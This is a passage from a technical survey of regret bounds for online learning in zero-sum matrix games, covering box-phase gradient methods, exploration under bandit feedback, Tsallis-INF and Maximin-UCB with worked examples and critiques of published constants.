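The starting distance is at most 2r, so the first term is at most 2r²/η = 2/D1. With payoffs between 0 and 1, g_t² is at most 1, so the second term is at most T2/(2·D1·T1). Zhang's algorithm builds on this one. Zhang describes its update as the standard projected gradient step and credits it to Martin Zinkevich (2003).

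The rate depends on the size of the box. If the probability could range from 0 to 1, the first term could be as large as 1/(2η) and the second ηT/2, and the best choice of η would give a bound of order √T, much as it does for Hedge. If the learner already knows x* to within about 1/√T1, the first term is only r²/η. The learner can then use a step as small as 1/T1, which makes both terms constants when T2 is about T1.

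The second part is (x* − x_t) times the error in column j_t. Each of the first k − 1 probabilities differs from its value in x* by at most 2r, and the last one by at most 2(k − 1)r, so the differences add up to at most 4(k − 1)r. Each entry is off by at most 1/√T1, so the second part is at most 4(k − 1)/(D1·T1) per round. The gradient steps already control the regret that a fixed estimate would cause, which leaves a product of two errors of order 1/√T1.

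Adding the two parts, a phase costs at most

(k − 1)·(2/D1 + 4.5·T2/(D1·T1)).

Since T2 = t and T1 = t/(2 ln(nmT²)), the ratio T2/T1 is 2 ln(nmT²), whatever the length of the phase, so every phase adds regret proportional to log T. Each phase doubles the number of rounds played, so there are at most log₂ T phases, and the total regret is proportional to (log T)². Shortening the phases to T1 would not help, because each would add only constant regret but the learner would need about log T times as many.

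In the phase worked out above, the formula gives 4 for the starting distance, 76 for the steps and 612 for the product of errors. Against the best-responding opponent, the first two terms were only 0.44 and 17. The third term covers an opponent who knows the errors in Â. If every entry were off by the full 0.01 in the most harmful direction, such an opponent could choose columns in proportions that keep the learner's strategy at the lower end of the box, and win up to 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 a round, or about 300 over the phase.

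### The original proof

Maiti and colleagues reach the same rate with a longer proof that follows the learner's path through the box. For each row, they cut the phase at every round in which that row's probability is at an end of its range. Between consecutive cuts, the probability either returns to the end it left or crosses to the other one.

A piece of the path that returns to its starting point adds at most its own length divided by 2·D1·T1 to the regret. Crossing a range of width 2r can add much more. To cross, the learner needs values of g that sum to about 2√T1, and if x* is a distance r from x', that distance alone can add 2/D1. A phase can contain up to T2/(2√T1) crossings. If each one added 2/D1, the total regret would again be of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

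However, the crossings alternate in direction, so the loss on an upward crossing becomes a gain on the way down, and at most one crossing in the phase is unpaired. This gives a bound of 6/D1 + 3·T2/(D1·T1) for each row, not counting the product of errors. The gradient argument gives 2/D1 + T2/(2·D1·T1). It needs no pairing because the squared distance (δ_t − θ)² returns to its old value after every round trip, so the gains and losses cancel in the sum. The path argument also limits how often the opponent can play one column without playing the other, and the paper's two-by-two algorithm for bandit feedback relies on this limit.

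### The theorem and its constant

In its short form, the theorem states that the Nash regret in a game with a unique equilibrium is at most (log T)²/Δ_A, where Δ_A depends only on the matrix. The full version is

R_Nash ≤ c1·k²·k!·log(nmT)/(Δ_min·Δ_g) + c2·k²·k!·(log(nmT))²/|D|,

where c1 and c2 are fixed numbers, and Δ_min and Δ_g count as 1 if they are larger. The first term pays for the burn-in and the second for the phases in the box. D is the determinant in the denominator of Cramer's formula, which generalises the D of two-by-two games, and Δ_min is the smallest determinant in the numerators, which is 1/3 in the example game.

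If the equilibrium is pure, k is 1 and the learner has no probabilities to adjust. It plays the equilibrium row in every round after the burn-in and incurs no further regret, so only the log T term remains. For two-by-two games with a mixed equilibrium, D is at least twice the smallest difference between two entries in the same row or column, so the bound is of order (log T)² divided by that difference.

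The factor k²·k! makes the theorem very weak for larger games. It is 8 for k = 2, 3,000 for k = 5 and about 360 million for k = 10. The factorial comes from a lemma that bounds how much the determinant of a k by k matrix changes when each entry changes by at most ε. The determinant is a sum of k! products with k factors each, so it changes by at most k·k!·ε. This bound allows for the worst case, in which all the products change in the same direction.

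Maiti and colleagues suggest, but do not work out, a remedy based on perturbation theory. The relative change in a determinant is at most about k times the matrix's condition number times the relative size of the error. The condition number measures how much a matrix can magnify errors. For example, consider the ten-by-ten matrix whose diagonal entries rise in equal steps from 0.4 to 0.6 and whose other entries are zero. Its condition number is 1.5 and its determinant is about 0.0009. To first order, errors of size ε in the entries change the determinant by at most about 20ε times its value, while the lemma's bound is about 40 billion ε times its value. For matrices like this one, a sharper analysis could remove nearly all of the factorial.

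Some dependence on the gaps is probably unavoidable. Maiti and colleagues point out that parameters such as Δ_g arise naturally in the number of samples needed to find an equilibrium, and that their earlier paper showed they are necessary for that task. But a result about finding an equilibrium does not give a lower bound on regret.

Until a candidate passes the tests, the learner keeps solving its average matrix, with regret of order √(T log T) at most. A large constant delays the improvement, but it need not make the learner worse than one that always solves its average matrix. The determinant test requires k²·k!/D to be smaller than about 1/(10ε_t) before the box phases begin. This keeps the regret from each phase to order √(t'·log T), where t' is the length of the burn-in, and the total over all phases within order √(T log T). The √(T log T) bound therefore holds for every matrix with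 a unique equilibrium, and improves to (log T)² in games long enough for the tests to pass.

The confidence bounds depend on T, so the learner has to know T in advance. If it doesn't, it can guess T and restart with the guess squared whenever a run reaches the guessed length, as Zhang's algorithm does. Squaring the guess doubles its logarithm, so the regret bounds of successive runs grow geometrically and the last run dominates the total.

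### Games with more than one equilibrium

The tests depend on the uniqueness assumption. Suppose the example game has a third row identical to row 2. The learner can then split the probability 2/3 between rows 2 and 3 in any way, and every split is an equilibrium strategy. Row 3 earns exactly V against y*, so its gap is zero and no amount of data can show that it earns less than V. A learner using the tests above would therefore stay in the burn-in phase for the whole game, with regret of order √T.

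Maiti and colleagues handle this by relaxing the third test, which now requires only that no outside row or column be clearly better for the player who would use it, rather than that each be clearly worse. The learner looks for a square submatrix that passes this test and has reliable determinants and an equilibrium that uses all of its actions. If one exists, the learner runs the box phase on it for the next t rounds. Otherwise, it plays the equilibrium of the average matrix for those rounds. In the game with the repeated row, the submatrix of rows 1 and 2 passes because row 3 never looks better than row 2 by more than the noise level.

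The method relies on a 1948 result of Bohnenblust and co-workers, including Shapley, that every basic solution comes from some square submatrix through the determinant formula, so the learner always has a suitable submatrix to find. They called an equilibrium basic if neither player's strategy is a midpoint between two other equilibrium strategies. In the game with the repeated row, the learner's basic strategies put the whole 2/3 on row 2 or on row 3.

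The learner may at first accept a wrong submatrix because a row or column outside it is better by an amount too small to detect. In a given matrix, each such gap has a fixed size, so the learner can detect it after a number of rounds proportional to log T. The resulting regret bound depends on the determinants of all the submatrices that give basic solutions and on the gaps of those that do not.

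Maiti and colleagues outline this extension but omit the detailed analysis, which they call analogous to the case of a unique equilibrium. Zhang credits them with (log T)² regret in every finite game, whether or not the equilibrium is unique, for a learner that sees the whole matrix and the opponent's actions. The result for a unique equilibrium is better established because it has a complete written proof.

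### Experiments

Maiti and colleagues compared their algorithm with Hedge and with a learner that plays the equilibrium of its average matrix in every round. They used four square diagonal matrices, of sizes 10, 20, 50 and 100, with diagonal entries rising in equal steps from 0.4 to 0.6. The opponent knew the learner's strategy and played a best response in every round. They ran each algorithm 100 times for each of seven game lengths, from ten rounds to ten million.

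They plotted the logarithm of the regret against the logarithm of T, so that regret proportional to √T appears as a line with slope 1/2. The slope for (log T)² is 2/ln T, which falls from about 0.22 at ten thousand rounds to 0.12 at ten million. For all four matrices, the slopes of Hedge and of the average-matrix learner approached 1/2, while the slope of the new algorithm kept decreasing. Its regret was also lower in the longer games. They saw no sign of regret growing exponentially as the support grew to 100 actions.

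These experiments cannot have used the published thresholds. For the ten-by-ten matrix, the determinant test requires estimating every entry to within about 4 × 10⁻¹³, which would take the learner more than 10²⁶ rounds. Until then the learner plays the equilibrium of its average matrix, so its regret would have matched that of the learner it outperformed. The tested version must have left the burn-in phase far sooner. The experiments therefore support the method of small corrections inside a box, but they do not test the algorithm with the constants from the theorem.

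The test games were also favourable. Every row and column has positive probability at equilibrium, and in the ten-by-ten game each row's probability is between 0.08 and 0.13, so the learner had no useless rows to find and drop. The matrices are well-conditioned, and the authors expect the factorial to be an artefact of the proof in that case. The experiments also include only one kind of opponent, not the two-phase opponent that exposed the weakness of matrix-game UCB.

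## 2023 to 2025: the cost of exploring when only played entries are seen

A learner that sees the whole noisy matrix improves its estimate of every entry in every round, whichever column the opponent plays. In the setting of O'Donoghue and colleagues, the learner sees only its own reward and the opponent's column, so it samples entry (i, j) only when it plays row i and the opponent plays column j. Maiti and colleagues still obtained (log T)² regret growth under this feedback for games with two rows and two columns, but left larger games open.

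### Rows the learner must try, and columns it cannot

Suppose again that diag(2/3, 1/3) has a third row with payoff 1/9 in both columns, which is 1/9 less than the value. With full-matrix feedback, the learner can rule this row out without playing it. If it sees only the entries played, it has to try the row on the order of ln T/(1/9)² = 81 ln T times, and each try adds 1/9 to the regret against an opponent at equilibrium. The total is about 9 ln T, or 124 after a million rounds. Exploration adds the same regret in ordinary bandit problems, and it is small enough for a polylogarithmic bound.

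Columns are harder to explore than rows because the learner does not choose them. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors never plays rock, the learner never sees any entry in the rock column. An opponent of this kind made Thompson sampling lose 1/4 per round forever.

The opponent can also play one column rarely, so that the learner knows it much less well than the others. In diag(2/3, 1/3), the equilibrium probability of row 1 is (A22 − A21)/D, and both A22 and D depend on column 2. If column 2 has come up only N times, the learner's estimate of this probability has an error of order 1/√N, however well it knows column 1. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the learner has played close to its equilibrium strategy, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.38/√N. With N = 10,000 in a million rounds, this is 0.0038, compared with 0.0007 if column 2 had come up at its equilibrium rate.

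Making small corrections inside a box around the estimate then works less well. The box must extend about r = 1/√N to each side to contain x*. Over T rounds with step η, the gradient argument bounds the regret by 2r²/η + ηT/2. This bound is smallest at η = 2r/√T, where it equals 2r√T = 2√(T/N).

| Times column 2 came up in a million rounds | Half-width of the box | Bound 2√(T/N) |
|---|---|---|
| 666,667 (equilibrium rate) | 0.0012 | 2.4 |
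| 10,000 | 0.01 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 200 |

At the equilibrium rate, N grows in proportion to T and the bound stays constant. If the opponent keeps N fixed, the bound grows like √T again.

### Why withholding a column does not pay

This calculation leaves out what the opponent loses by rarely playing column 2. An opponent who plays it in only 1% of rounds plays column 1 with probability 0.99, about 0.66 above its equilibrium probability. By the formula 2/9 + d·e, a learner with d = 0.01 earns about 0.0066 per round more than the value of the game, or 6,600 over a million rounds, far more than the 20 in the table.

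The learner collects this gain without having to detect that the opponent is withholding anything. Each play of column 1 raises the probability of row 1 twice as much as each play of column 2 lowers it, so if column 2 comes up in fewer than two thirds of the rounds, the probability drifts to the upper end of the box and stays near it. The upper end is at least 1/3 because the box contains x*, so there the learner earns at least V against column 1, and exactly V if x* is the upper end.

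Rounds in which the probability is stuck at the upper end and the opponent plays column 1 therefore add no regret, however many there are. In the remaining rounds, the upward moves must roughly balance the downward ones, apart from one crossing of the box. Maiti and colleagues turn this into a bound on the number of rounds that can add regret. In the example game, if column 2 comes up N times and column 1 more often, at most

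4N + 3√T1 + 1

rounds count, where 1/√T1 is the error margin of the least accurate entry. For N = 10,000 and T1 = 10,000 this is about 40,300, even if the opponent has played column 1 a million times. The gradient bound then depends on N instead of T, which removes the √(T/N) factor. The opponent has to show column 2 or let the learner earn at least the value.

An opponent can avoid playing a column without loss if its equilibrium strategy does not use that column, as in the Thompson sampling example. In a two-by-two game whose only equilibrium is mixed, the opponent needs both columns to avoid a loss.

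### Exploring a two-by-two game

The box method needs a reasonable initial estimate, which the learner has to obtain against an opponent who may not cooperate. In the approach of Maiti and colleagues, the learner plays mixtures that earn at least V against one of the two columns. The opponent can then cause regret only by playing the other column, which reveals entries the learner needs.

The simplest mixture of this kind is a single row. The larger entry in any column is at least V, so a learner who knows which row is better against column 1 can play that row and earn at least V whenever the opponent plays column 1. More generally, a mixture is safe against a column if it plays that column's better row at least as often as x* does.

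The learner can find such a mixture without knowing x*. At a mixed equilibrium, the probability of row i is 1 − g/|D|, where g is the difference between the two entries in row i. With payoffs between 0 and 1, |D| is at most 2, so this probability is at most 1 − g/2. The learner plays row i with probability 1 − ĝ/3, where ĝ is its estimate of g. Dividing by 3 instead of 2 leaves room for error in the estimate.

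Call a row or column separated when the estimated difference between its two entries is at least ten times the larger of their error margins. The error margin of an entry seen N times is √(2 ln(T²)/N). Exploration goes as follows:

1. The learner plays (1/2, 1/2) until one column is separated. One of the columns comes up in at least half of the rounds, so the opponent cannot prevent this. Let i be the better row in that column.
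2. It plays row i alone, which is safe against that column. Each time the other column comes up, it plays (1/2, 1/2) for one round and then returns to row i. This continues until either row i or the other column is separated.
3. It uses safe mixtures to find the order of the remaining pairs of entries. If one row turns out to be better against both columns, or if there is a pure equilibrium, it plays the corresponding row for the rest of the game.
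4. Otherwise it alternates between two mixtures, one safe against each column, and switches whenever the opponent plays the column that can hurt it. It stops when the smallest estimated gap is at least ten times the largest error margin.

### Exploration in the example game

In an example with the matrix diag(2/3, 1/3) and T = 100 million, the opponent plays a best response in every round and the observed averages equal the true entries. A gap of 1/3 then requires about 66,300 observations of each entry, and a gap of 2/3 requires about 16,600. The learner's mixtures are written as (row 1, row 2).

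| Learner's mixture | Opponent's column | Until | Rounds | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | 2 | column 2 is separated | 132,600 | 7,400 |
| (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2) in turn | 1, then 2 | row 2 is separated | 132,600 | 18,400 |
| (1/9, 8/9) | 1 | column 1 is separated | 149,200 | 22,100 |
| (7/9, 2/9) and (1/9, 8/9) in turn | 2, then 1 | every entry has 66,300 observations | 895,200 | 132,600 |

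In the third line, row 2 is the better row against column 2 and its estimated gap is 1/3, so the learner plays row 2 with probability 1 − 1/9. If the opponent plays column 2 to hide column 1, the learner earns 0.074 per round more than the game's value. If the opponent plays column 1, the learner loses 0.148 per round and sees the top left entry with probability 1/9 each round.

The learner spends most of the exploration phase waiting to observe that entry. It needs on the order of log T/Δ² observations, where Δ is the smallest difference between two entries that share a row or column. A safe mixture may play the required row with probability only about Δ, so each observation can take about 1/Δ rounds. The exploration phase can therefore last on the order of log T/Δ³ rounds.

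Exploration takes 1.31 million rounds in total and adds about 180,500 to the regret. Both numbers grow in proportion to ln T, so they would only double in a game of 10^16 rounds. But at a hundred million rounds, √T is 10,000 and Exp3's regret bound for two rows is about 31,000, so with these thresholds the algorithm improves on that bound only in much longer games.

### The switch to small corrections

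When exploration ends, every entry in the example is accurate to within 1/30. The learner computes the equilibrium of its average matrix and starts the gradient routine in a box extending 0.067 on either side of 1/3. The routine is the same as with full-matrix feedback, except that each phase lasts until every entry has gained at least as many observations as the least observed entry had when the phase began.

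The opponent can therefore prolong a phase for as long as it likes by not playing a column, but the extra rounds add no regret. Each completed phase at least doubles the smallest count, so there are at most log₂ T phases. Each phase adds regret on the order of log T/Δ². One factor of 1/Δ arises because x* may play one of the rows rarely, so the opponent must play a column many times before the learner has seen both of its entries. The other arises because on the order of 1/Δ rounds of the more common column can add regret for each round of the rarer one.

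For games with a unique equilibrium, the theorem is

R_Nash ≤ c1·log T/Δ³ + c2·(log T)²/Δ²,

where c1 and c2 are fixed numbers. With full-matrix feedback, the bound for two-by-two games was of order (log T)²/Δ. If Δ = 0.1 and T is a million, and we ignore the constants, the full-matrix bound is 1,900 and the two terms of the new bound are 13,800 and 19,100. The log T term is the larger one whenever ln T is less than 1/Δ. For Δ = 0.05 that includes every game shorter than about 485 million rounds.

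These figures compare two upper bounds. No one has shown that a learner who sees only played entries must have regret of order 1/Δ³ or 1/Δ², and a better algorithm or analysis might narrow the gap. Maiti and colleagues list proving lower bounds that depend on the matrix as an open problem. A proof would require constructing similar matrices that the learner cannot tell apart and working out how an opponent should play in each.

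### Short games, unknown lengths and several equilibria

Maiti and colleagues add a safeguard for games that are too short for the learner to benefit from exploring. The learner counts the exploration rounds in which it could have lost, and when the count reaches √T, it switches to matrix-game UCB for the rest of the game. This keeps the worst-case regret at order √T, up to logarithmic factors. In the example, against a best-responding opponent, every exploration round adds to the count, and the learner would switch to UCB in any game shorter than about four trillion rounds. If the learner does not know T, it can restart with a doubled guess, which adds another factor of log T.

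Two-by-two games with more than one equilibrium are easier in one respect: they always have a pure equilibrium, so the learner only has to find an optimal row. The procedure is similar to the one for a unique equilibrium, except that the learner also compares two diagonally opposite entries and commits to a row once it can tell them apart. The usual tests can't separate equal entries, however much data the learner collects, but such ties also limit what the opponent can gain. The case-by-case analysis is brief, and several steps refer back to the proof for a unique equilibrium.

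### Experiments

Maiti and colleagues tested the algorithm against UCB and Exp3 on diag(2/3, 1/3), with 128 trials for each of eight game lengths from ten rounds to a hundred million. They used three opponents:

- one who plays the equilibrium for the first half of the game and a best response for the second half;
- one who plays a best response throughout;
- one who, in the first half, plays either the equilibrium or a best response depending on the learner's current strategy, and then plays a best response.

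The first and third opponents follow the two-phase plan behind the lower bound for UCB. Against all three opponents, the new algorithm had lower regret than UCB and Exp3 in the longer games. As in the full-matrix experiments, the slopes on the logarithmic regret plots fell steadily for the new algorithm and approached 1/2 for UCB and Exp3.

As with the full-matrix experiments, the tested version cannot have used the published thresholds. With those thresholds, exploration alone would have added about 180,500 to the regret against the second opponent over a hundred million rounds, nearly six times Exp3's guarantee. With the √T safeguard, the learner would have run UCB for almost the whole game, and its regret would have grown like UCB's. The results support the design but provide little evidence about the constants in the theorem. They also come from a single matrix with large gaps, so they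 do not test how regret grows as Δ shrinks.

### When one party chooses both the row and the column

Exploration is much simpler if the aim is to estimate an equilibrium and the opponent cooperates. *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* studies this case, where the two players together can sample any entry. If they sample every entry 8 ln(2nm/δ)/ε² times, then with probability at least 1 − δ neither player can gain more than ε by deviating from the equilibrium of the matrix of sample averages. For a two-by-two game with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 406,000 samples of each entry. Regret during sampling is not counted, the row player does not have to wait for the opponent to play a column, and every column is estimated with the same accuracy.

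Some fixed games need far fewer samples if the players only want a pair of strategies whose average reward is within ε of V. For the matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, about 1/ε samples suffice, up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/ε². The average reward is V + D·d·e, and with N samples of each entry the players' errors d and e are each about 1/√N, so their product is about 1/N. In the regret problem, a best response keeps e large, so the learner's loss is proportional to its own error of about 1/√N.

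For two-by-two games, the same paper proves lower bounds that match its sampling methods up to logarithmic factors, which no one has done for regret. *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) extends the 1/ε rate to games of any size, including games with several equilibria. Its method solves a series of linear programs to find the support of an equilibrium, then computes the equilibrium on that support. The number of samples is proportional to nm/ε, up to a logarithmic factor and constants that depend on the matrix, and the estimate has a bias of at most ε.

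### Why larger games stayed open

Maiti and colleagues say the main difficulty in larger games is exploring every entry sufficiently while keeping regret low. With two columns, if the learner's mixture is safe against one, the opponent can cause regret only by playing the other, so the learner knows which column the opponent must show. With three or more columns, a mixture that is safe against one may lose to several others, and the opponent can keep playing one of these and never show the rest.

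The exploration procedure also handles each possible ordering of four entries separately, and the number of orderings grows very quickly with the size of the matrix. The box becomes harder to handle too. In a two-by-two game, the learner adjusts a single probability, and the whole argument depends on how often the rarer column appears. With a larger support, the learner adjusts several probabilities, and each column it observes may change all of them. Zhang, who solved the general case in September 2026, describes the obstacle as unequal estimation errors spread over several interacting adjustments.

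## 2025 to mid-2026: regret against the best pure strategy

Most of the difficulty so far has come from mixed equilibria, where the learner must play rows in the right proportions. If some single row guarantees as much as any mixture, the learner only has to find that row, which is closer to an ordinary bandit problem. In 2025 and 2026, Shinji Ito, Haipeng Luo and co-workers studied how much this helps a learner who sees only the entries that are played. They first had both players run the same algorithm, then allowed an arbitrary opponent.

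### Tsallis-INF

Their main tool is a bandit algorithm that Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin introduced in *Tsallis-INF* (2018). Its regret is of order √T for arbitrary rewards and log T when every row has a fixed average reward, and the learner does not need to know which case applies.

Like Exp3, Tsallis-INF sees only its own reward and estimates what the other rows would have earned. If G(i) is the estimated total reward of row i so far, the algorithm plays row i in round t with probability

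4t/(λ − G(i))²,

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the inverse-square rule of Audibert and Bubeck, with a learning rate that shrinks as the game goes on. With rewards r between −1 and 1, the estimate for the played row is 1 − (1 − r)/x_t(i), and for every other row it is 1. The average is again the true reward. No estimate can exceed 1, so the algorithm does not need the uniform play that Exp3 mixes in.

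Suppose there are two rows and the second earns 0.1 less per round. Ignoring noise, it trails by 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, and Tsallis-INF plays it with probability 2.8%. After a million rounds the probability is 0.04%. For a gap Δ, the probability falls roughly as 4/(Δ²t) after t rounds. Each play of the second row adds Δ to the regret, so the total regret over T rounds is about 4 ln T/Δ.

### Self-play with rewards alone

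Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, let both players run Tsallis-INF. Each player sees only its own noisy reward and need not know that the other exists. Up to a constant factor, each player's external regret is at most

c1·log T + √(c2·T),

where c1 and c2 depend on the matrix. In one version of the bound, c2 is the number of rows and columns in the equilibrium supports, minus 2. For c1, take every action outside the supports, find how much a player would lose by using it against the other's equilibrium strategy, and add up the reciprocals of these gaps. In a game with a hundred rows and a hundred columns whose only equilibrium uses two of each, c2 is 2, compared with 100 in the worst-case bound.

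If the only equilibrium is pure, c2 is zero and the regret is logarithmic. The proof adds the row player's regret against its equilibrium row i* to the column player's regret against its equilibrium column j*. The rewards that the players actually received cancel, which leaves

S = E[ sum A(i*, j_t) − A(i_t, j*) ].

Every play of a wrong row adds that row's gap to S, and every play of a wrong column adds that column's gap. So S measures how many mistakes the players make. On the other side, the regret of Tsallis-INF against i* is at most

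19·E[ sum over t of (1/√t)·(sum over i ≠ i* of √x_t(i)) ],

which is small if the learner rarely plays other rows. The same holds for the column player. Combining the two bounds with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives S ≤ 19√(c1·H·S), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is about ln T + 0.58. Hence S ≤ 361·c1·H. This is a self-bounding argument: S is at most a multiple of its own square root, so it cannot be large.

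The order of this bound is the best possible. For any set of gaps up to 1/4, Ito and colleagues construct a matrix on which the two players' regrets sum to at least order c1·log T for every algorithm with reasonable worst-case regret, even if one algorithm controls both players. They also show that when the game has a unique pure equilibrium, the players' current strategies converge to it, not just their average strategies.

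A second version of the bound replaces the support sizes with a measure of how evenly the equilibrium strategies spread their probability. It helps when a mixed equilibrium is nearly pure, as in this game:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 3ε |
| Row 2 | 1 − ε | 2ε |

The equilibrium strategies are (1 − 3ε, 3ε) and (ε, 1 − ε). If ε is T^(−1/3), which is 0.01 in a game of a million rounds, the bound is of order T^(1/3) up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with 512 trials for each game length, Tsallis-INF's regret grew at about this rate, Exp3's grew like √T, and an ordinary UCB algorithm's grew in proportion to T. But the game here changes with T, and for any fixed ε the bound still contains a √T term.

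### A strict pure equilibrium and an arbitrary opponent

In self-play, the opponent's algorithm rarely makes mistakes, but an arbitrary opponent can make them on purpose to mislead the learner. External regret of order √T is then unavoidable, even in small games. Ito and colleagues therefore measured regret against V_pure, the reward that the best single row guarantees, in a paper at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory.

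Their first result concerns the uninformed learner, who sees only its own reward. Suppose the game has a strict pure equilibrium (i*, j*), meaning that either player would lose by deviating alone. The row gap of row i is A(i*, j*) − A(i, j*), and the column gap of column j is A(i*, j) − A(i*, j*). Write Δr and Δc for the smallest row gap and the smallest column gap. Then Tsallis-INF has pure-strategy maximin regret of order

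(1/Δc)·(sum over i ≠ i* of log T/Δr_i)

against every opponent. Since the equilibrium is pure, this is also a bound on Nash regret.

The proof tracks C, the expected number of rounds in which the opponent plays a column other than j*. These rounds can confuse the learner, but they also help it, because in each of them row i* earns at least Δc more than the game's value.

1. A learner who always played i* would earn at least C·Δc more than T·V_pure. So R_pure is at most the learner's regret against i*, minus C·Δc.
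2. Let S now be the sum, over all wrong rows, of the row gap times the expected number of plays. If the opponent always played j*, S would equal the regret against i*. Each deviation changes the comparison by at most 4, since rewards lie between −1 and 1, so S is at most the regret plus 4C.
3. The regret bound for Tsallis-INF and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality show that the regret is at most 19√(W·S), where W is H times the sum of the reciprocal row gaps.
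4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together and solving for the regret gives at most 361W + 38√(C·W).
5. By step 1, R_pure ≤ 361W + 38√(C·W) − C·Δc.

The damage from confusion grows like the square root of C, while the surplus grows in proportion to C. The right-hand side is therefore largest at C = 361W/Δc², where it equals 361W·(1 + 1/Δc). Beyond that point, each further deviation by the opponent adds more to the learner's surplus than to the damage from confusion.

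Earlier guarantees of logarithmic regret for Tsallis-INF required either nearly stationary rewards or an opponent running the same algorithm, and this one requires neither. For two-by-two games with a unique, pure equilibrium, it also improves on the 2023 bound of Maiti and co-workers, even though their learner sees the opponent's column. For a smallest gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, ignoring constants, the new bound is about 1,400, while the two terms of the 2023 bound are 13,800 and 19,100.

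The published constants make the logarithmic bound too large to be useful in games of moderate length, and Ito and colleagues did not try to optimise them. Tsallis-INF also has a worst-case bound of 8√(nT) + 2. In a game with two rows and Δr = Δc = 0.1, the logarithmic bound becomes smaller than the worst-case bound only after about 6.6 billion rounds.

### Games where mixing helps

When V is larger than V_pure, the learner's benchmark lies below what it could guarantee by mixing, and R_pure stays bounded for all T. Let Δmix = V − V_pure. Then R_pure equals the Nash regret minus Δmix·T, so

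R_pure ≤ 8√(nT) + 2 − Δmix·T ≤ 16n/Δmix + 2.

The square-root term is larger at first, but the linear term always exceeds it once T is large enough. Any algorithm with external regret of order √(nT) has a bound of this form.

In the example game diag(2/3, 1/3), Δmix is 2/9 and n is 2, so the bound is 146. The middle expression reaches this maximum at 648 rounds and is negative after about 2,610. The bound is not very informative here because V_pure is also the lowest entry. It is more informative for the matrix with rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 1), where V_pure is 1/4. A learner stuck on row 2 against column 1 would lose 1/4 per round relative to V_pure, whereas the theorem limits Tsallis-INF's total loss relative to V_pure to 130.

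Meanwhile, Tsallis-INF's Nash regret can keep growing, for the same reason as Hedge's. Against the opponent's equilibrium strategy in the game diag(2/3, 1/3), with rewards of 0 or 1, Tsallis-INF plays each row half the time on average. If the opponent plays column 1 less often by only 0.01/√T, the learner's total reward falls short of T times the value V by about √T/600, which is 17 over a hundred million rounds and 170 over ten billion. Regret against the pure-strategy benchmark doesn't reflect this shortfall because the benchmark is 2/9 below V in every round.

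V exceeds V_pure in every two-by-two game without a pure equilibrium, but not in every larger one. Ito and colleagues claim that it always does, and so state the bound for all games without a pure equilibrium. For a counterexample, if rock-paper-scissors is given a fourth row that always earns 0, the value is still 0 and the new row guarantees it, so Δmix = 0. The game still has no pure equilibrium, because against any single column the learner would switch to the row that beats it. For games like this one, the theorem gives only the √T bound.

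### Why the two gaps multiply

In self-play, the constant in front of log T contains the sum of 1/Δr and 1/Δc. Against an arbitrary opponent it contains their product. With both gaps equal to 0.01, these are 200 and 10,000. Ito and colleagues proved that an uninformed learner cannot avoid the product. Their construction uses a game of this kind, shown here with both gaps equal to 0.05, and a twin game with the two rows swapped:

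| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Row 2 | −0.05 | 0.95 |

The equilibrium is row 1 against column 1, with value 0. Row 2 is slightly worse than row 1 against column 1 but much better against column 2, so the opponent can hide row 2's weakness by occasionally playing column 2. If it does so in 2% of rounds, row 1 earns 0.001 on average and row 2 earns −0.03.

All rewards are +1 or −1, and the opponent plays this way for 947 rounds. That is too few for a learner to tell reliably which row is better, so in one of the two games it plays the worse row at least a twelfth of the time and ends up about 1.5 below the value. The opponent then plays column 1 for the rest of the game, which prevents the learner from earning back its loss.

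For smaller gaps, the opponent has to play column 2 with probability close to Δr. Against row 1, each such play costs it only Δc, so the disguise costs about Δr·Δc per round. The two rows then differ by a similar amount, and a learner needs about 1/(Δr·Δc)² rounds to detect such a difference. Multiplying the two gives a regret of order 1/(Δr·Δc). The exact lower bound is

min( 1/(13·Δr·Δc), √T )/156.

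The lower bound lacks the upper bound's log T factor, so the two do not quite match. An opponent running Tsallis-INF would not keep up the disguise, because it would shift towards column 1 to reduce its own regret.

### Maximin-UCB

An opponent can't disguise a row in this way if the learner sees which column the opponent plays. For the informed learner, Ito and colleagues propose Maximin-UCB, a small change to the matrix-game UCB algorithm of 2021. It adds a confidence bonus to the average of every entry and then plays a single row instead of the mixture the older algorithm plays.

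1. For an entry that has come up N times, let U be the average reward plus √((4 ln T + 2 ln(1 + N))/N). For an entry that has never come up, let U = 1.
2. Find the smallest U in each row, and play the row where this number is largest.

With high probability, every U is at least the true entry. The smallest U in the best pure row is then at least V_pure, and the smallest U in the row the learner plays is at least as large. So whichever column the opponent chooses, the resulting entry has U ≥ V_pure.

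Let Δ_ij = V_pure − A_ij. If this is positive, entry (i, j) can come up only while its U is too high by at least Δ_ij. The error is at most two bonuses, so the entry comes up at most about 24 ln T/Δ_ij² times, and each time costs Δ_ij. The pure-strategy maximin regret is therefore of order

sum of log T/Δ_ij over the entries with Δ_ij > 0.

The published proof counts one bonus where it needs two and has 6 in place of 24, which does not affect the order.

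Entries above V_pure do not appear in the sum, even if the learner knows little about them. The opponent also gains nothing by withholding a column, since an entry that never comes up adds no regret. The proof therefore avoids the obstacle that left the question open for larger games under Nash regret. As Zhang notes, the result also gives logarithmic Nash regret in every game where the learner has a pure optimal strategy, including rock-paper-scissors with the extra row.

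In other games, playing pure strategies can lead to large Nash regret. Maximin-UCB is deterministic, so an opponent who knows the algorithm can predict its next row. Against such an opponent in diag(2/3, 1/3), the learner earns nothing, as with fictitious play. Its pure-strategy maximin regret is zero, but its Nash regret is 2T/9. A mixing algorithm such as Tsallis-INF or the original matrix-game UCB does much better on this game.

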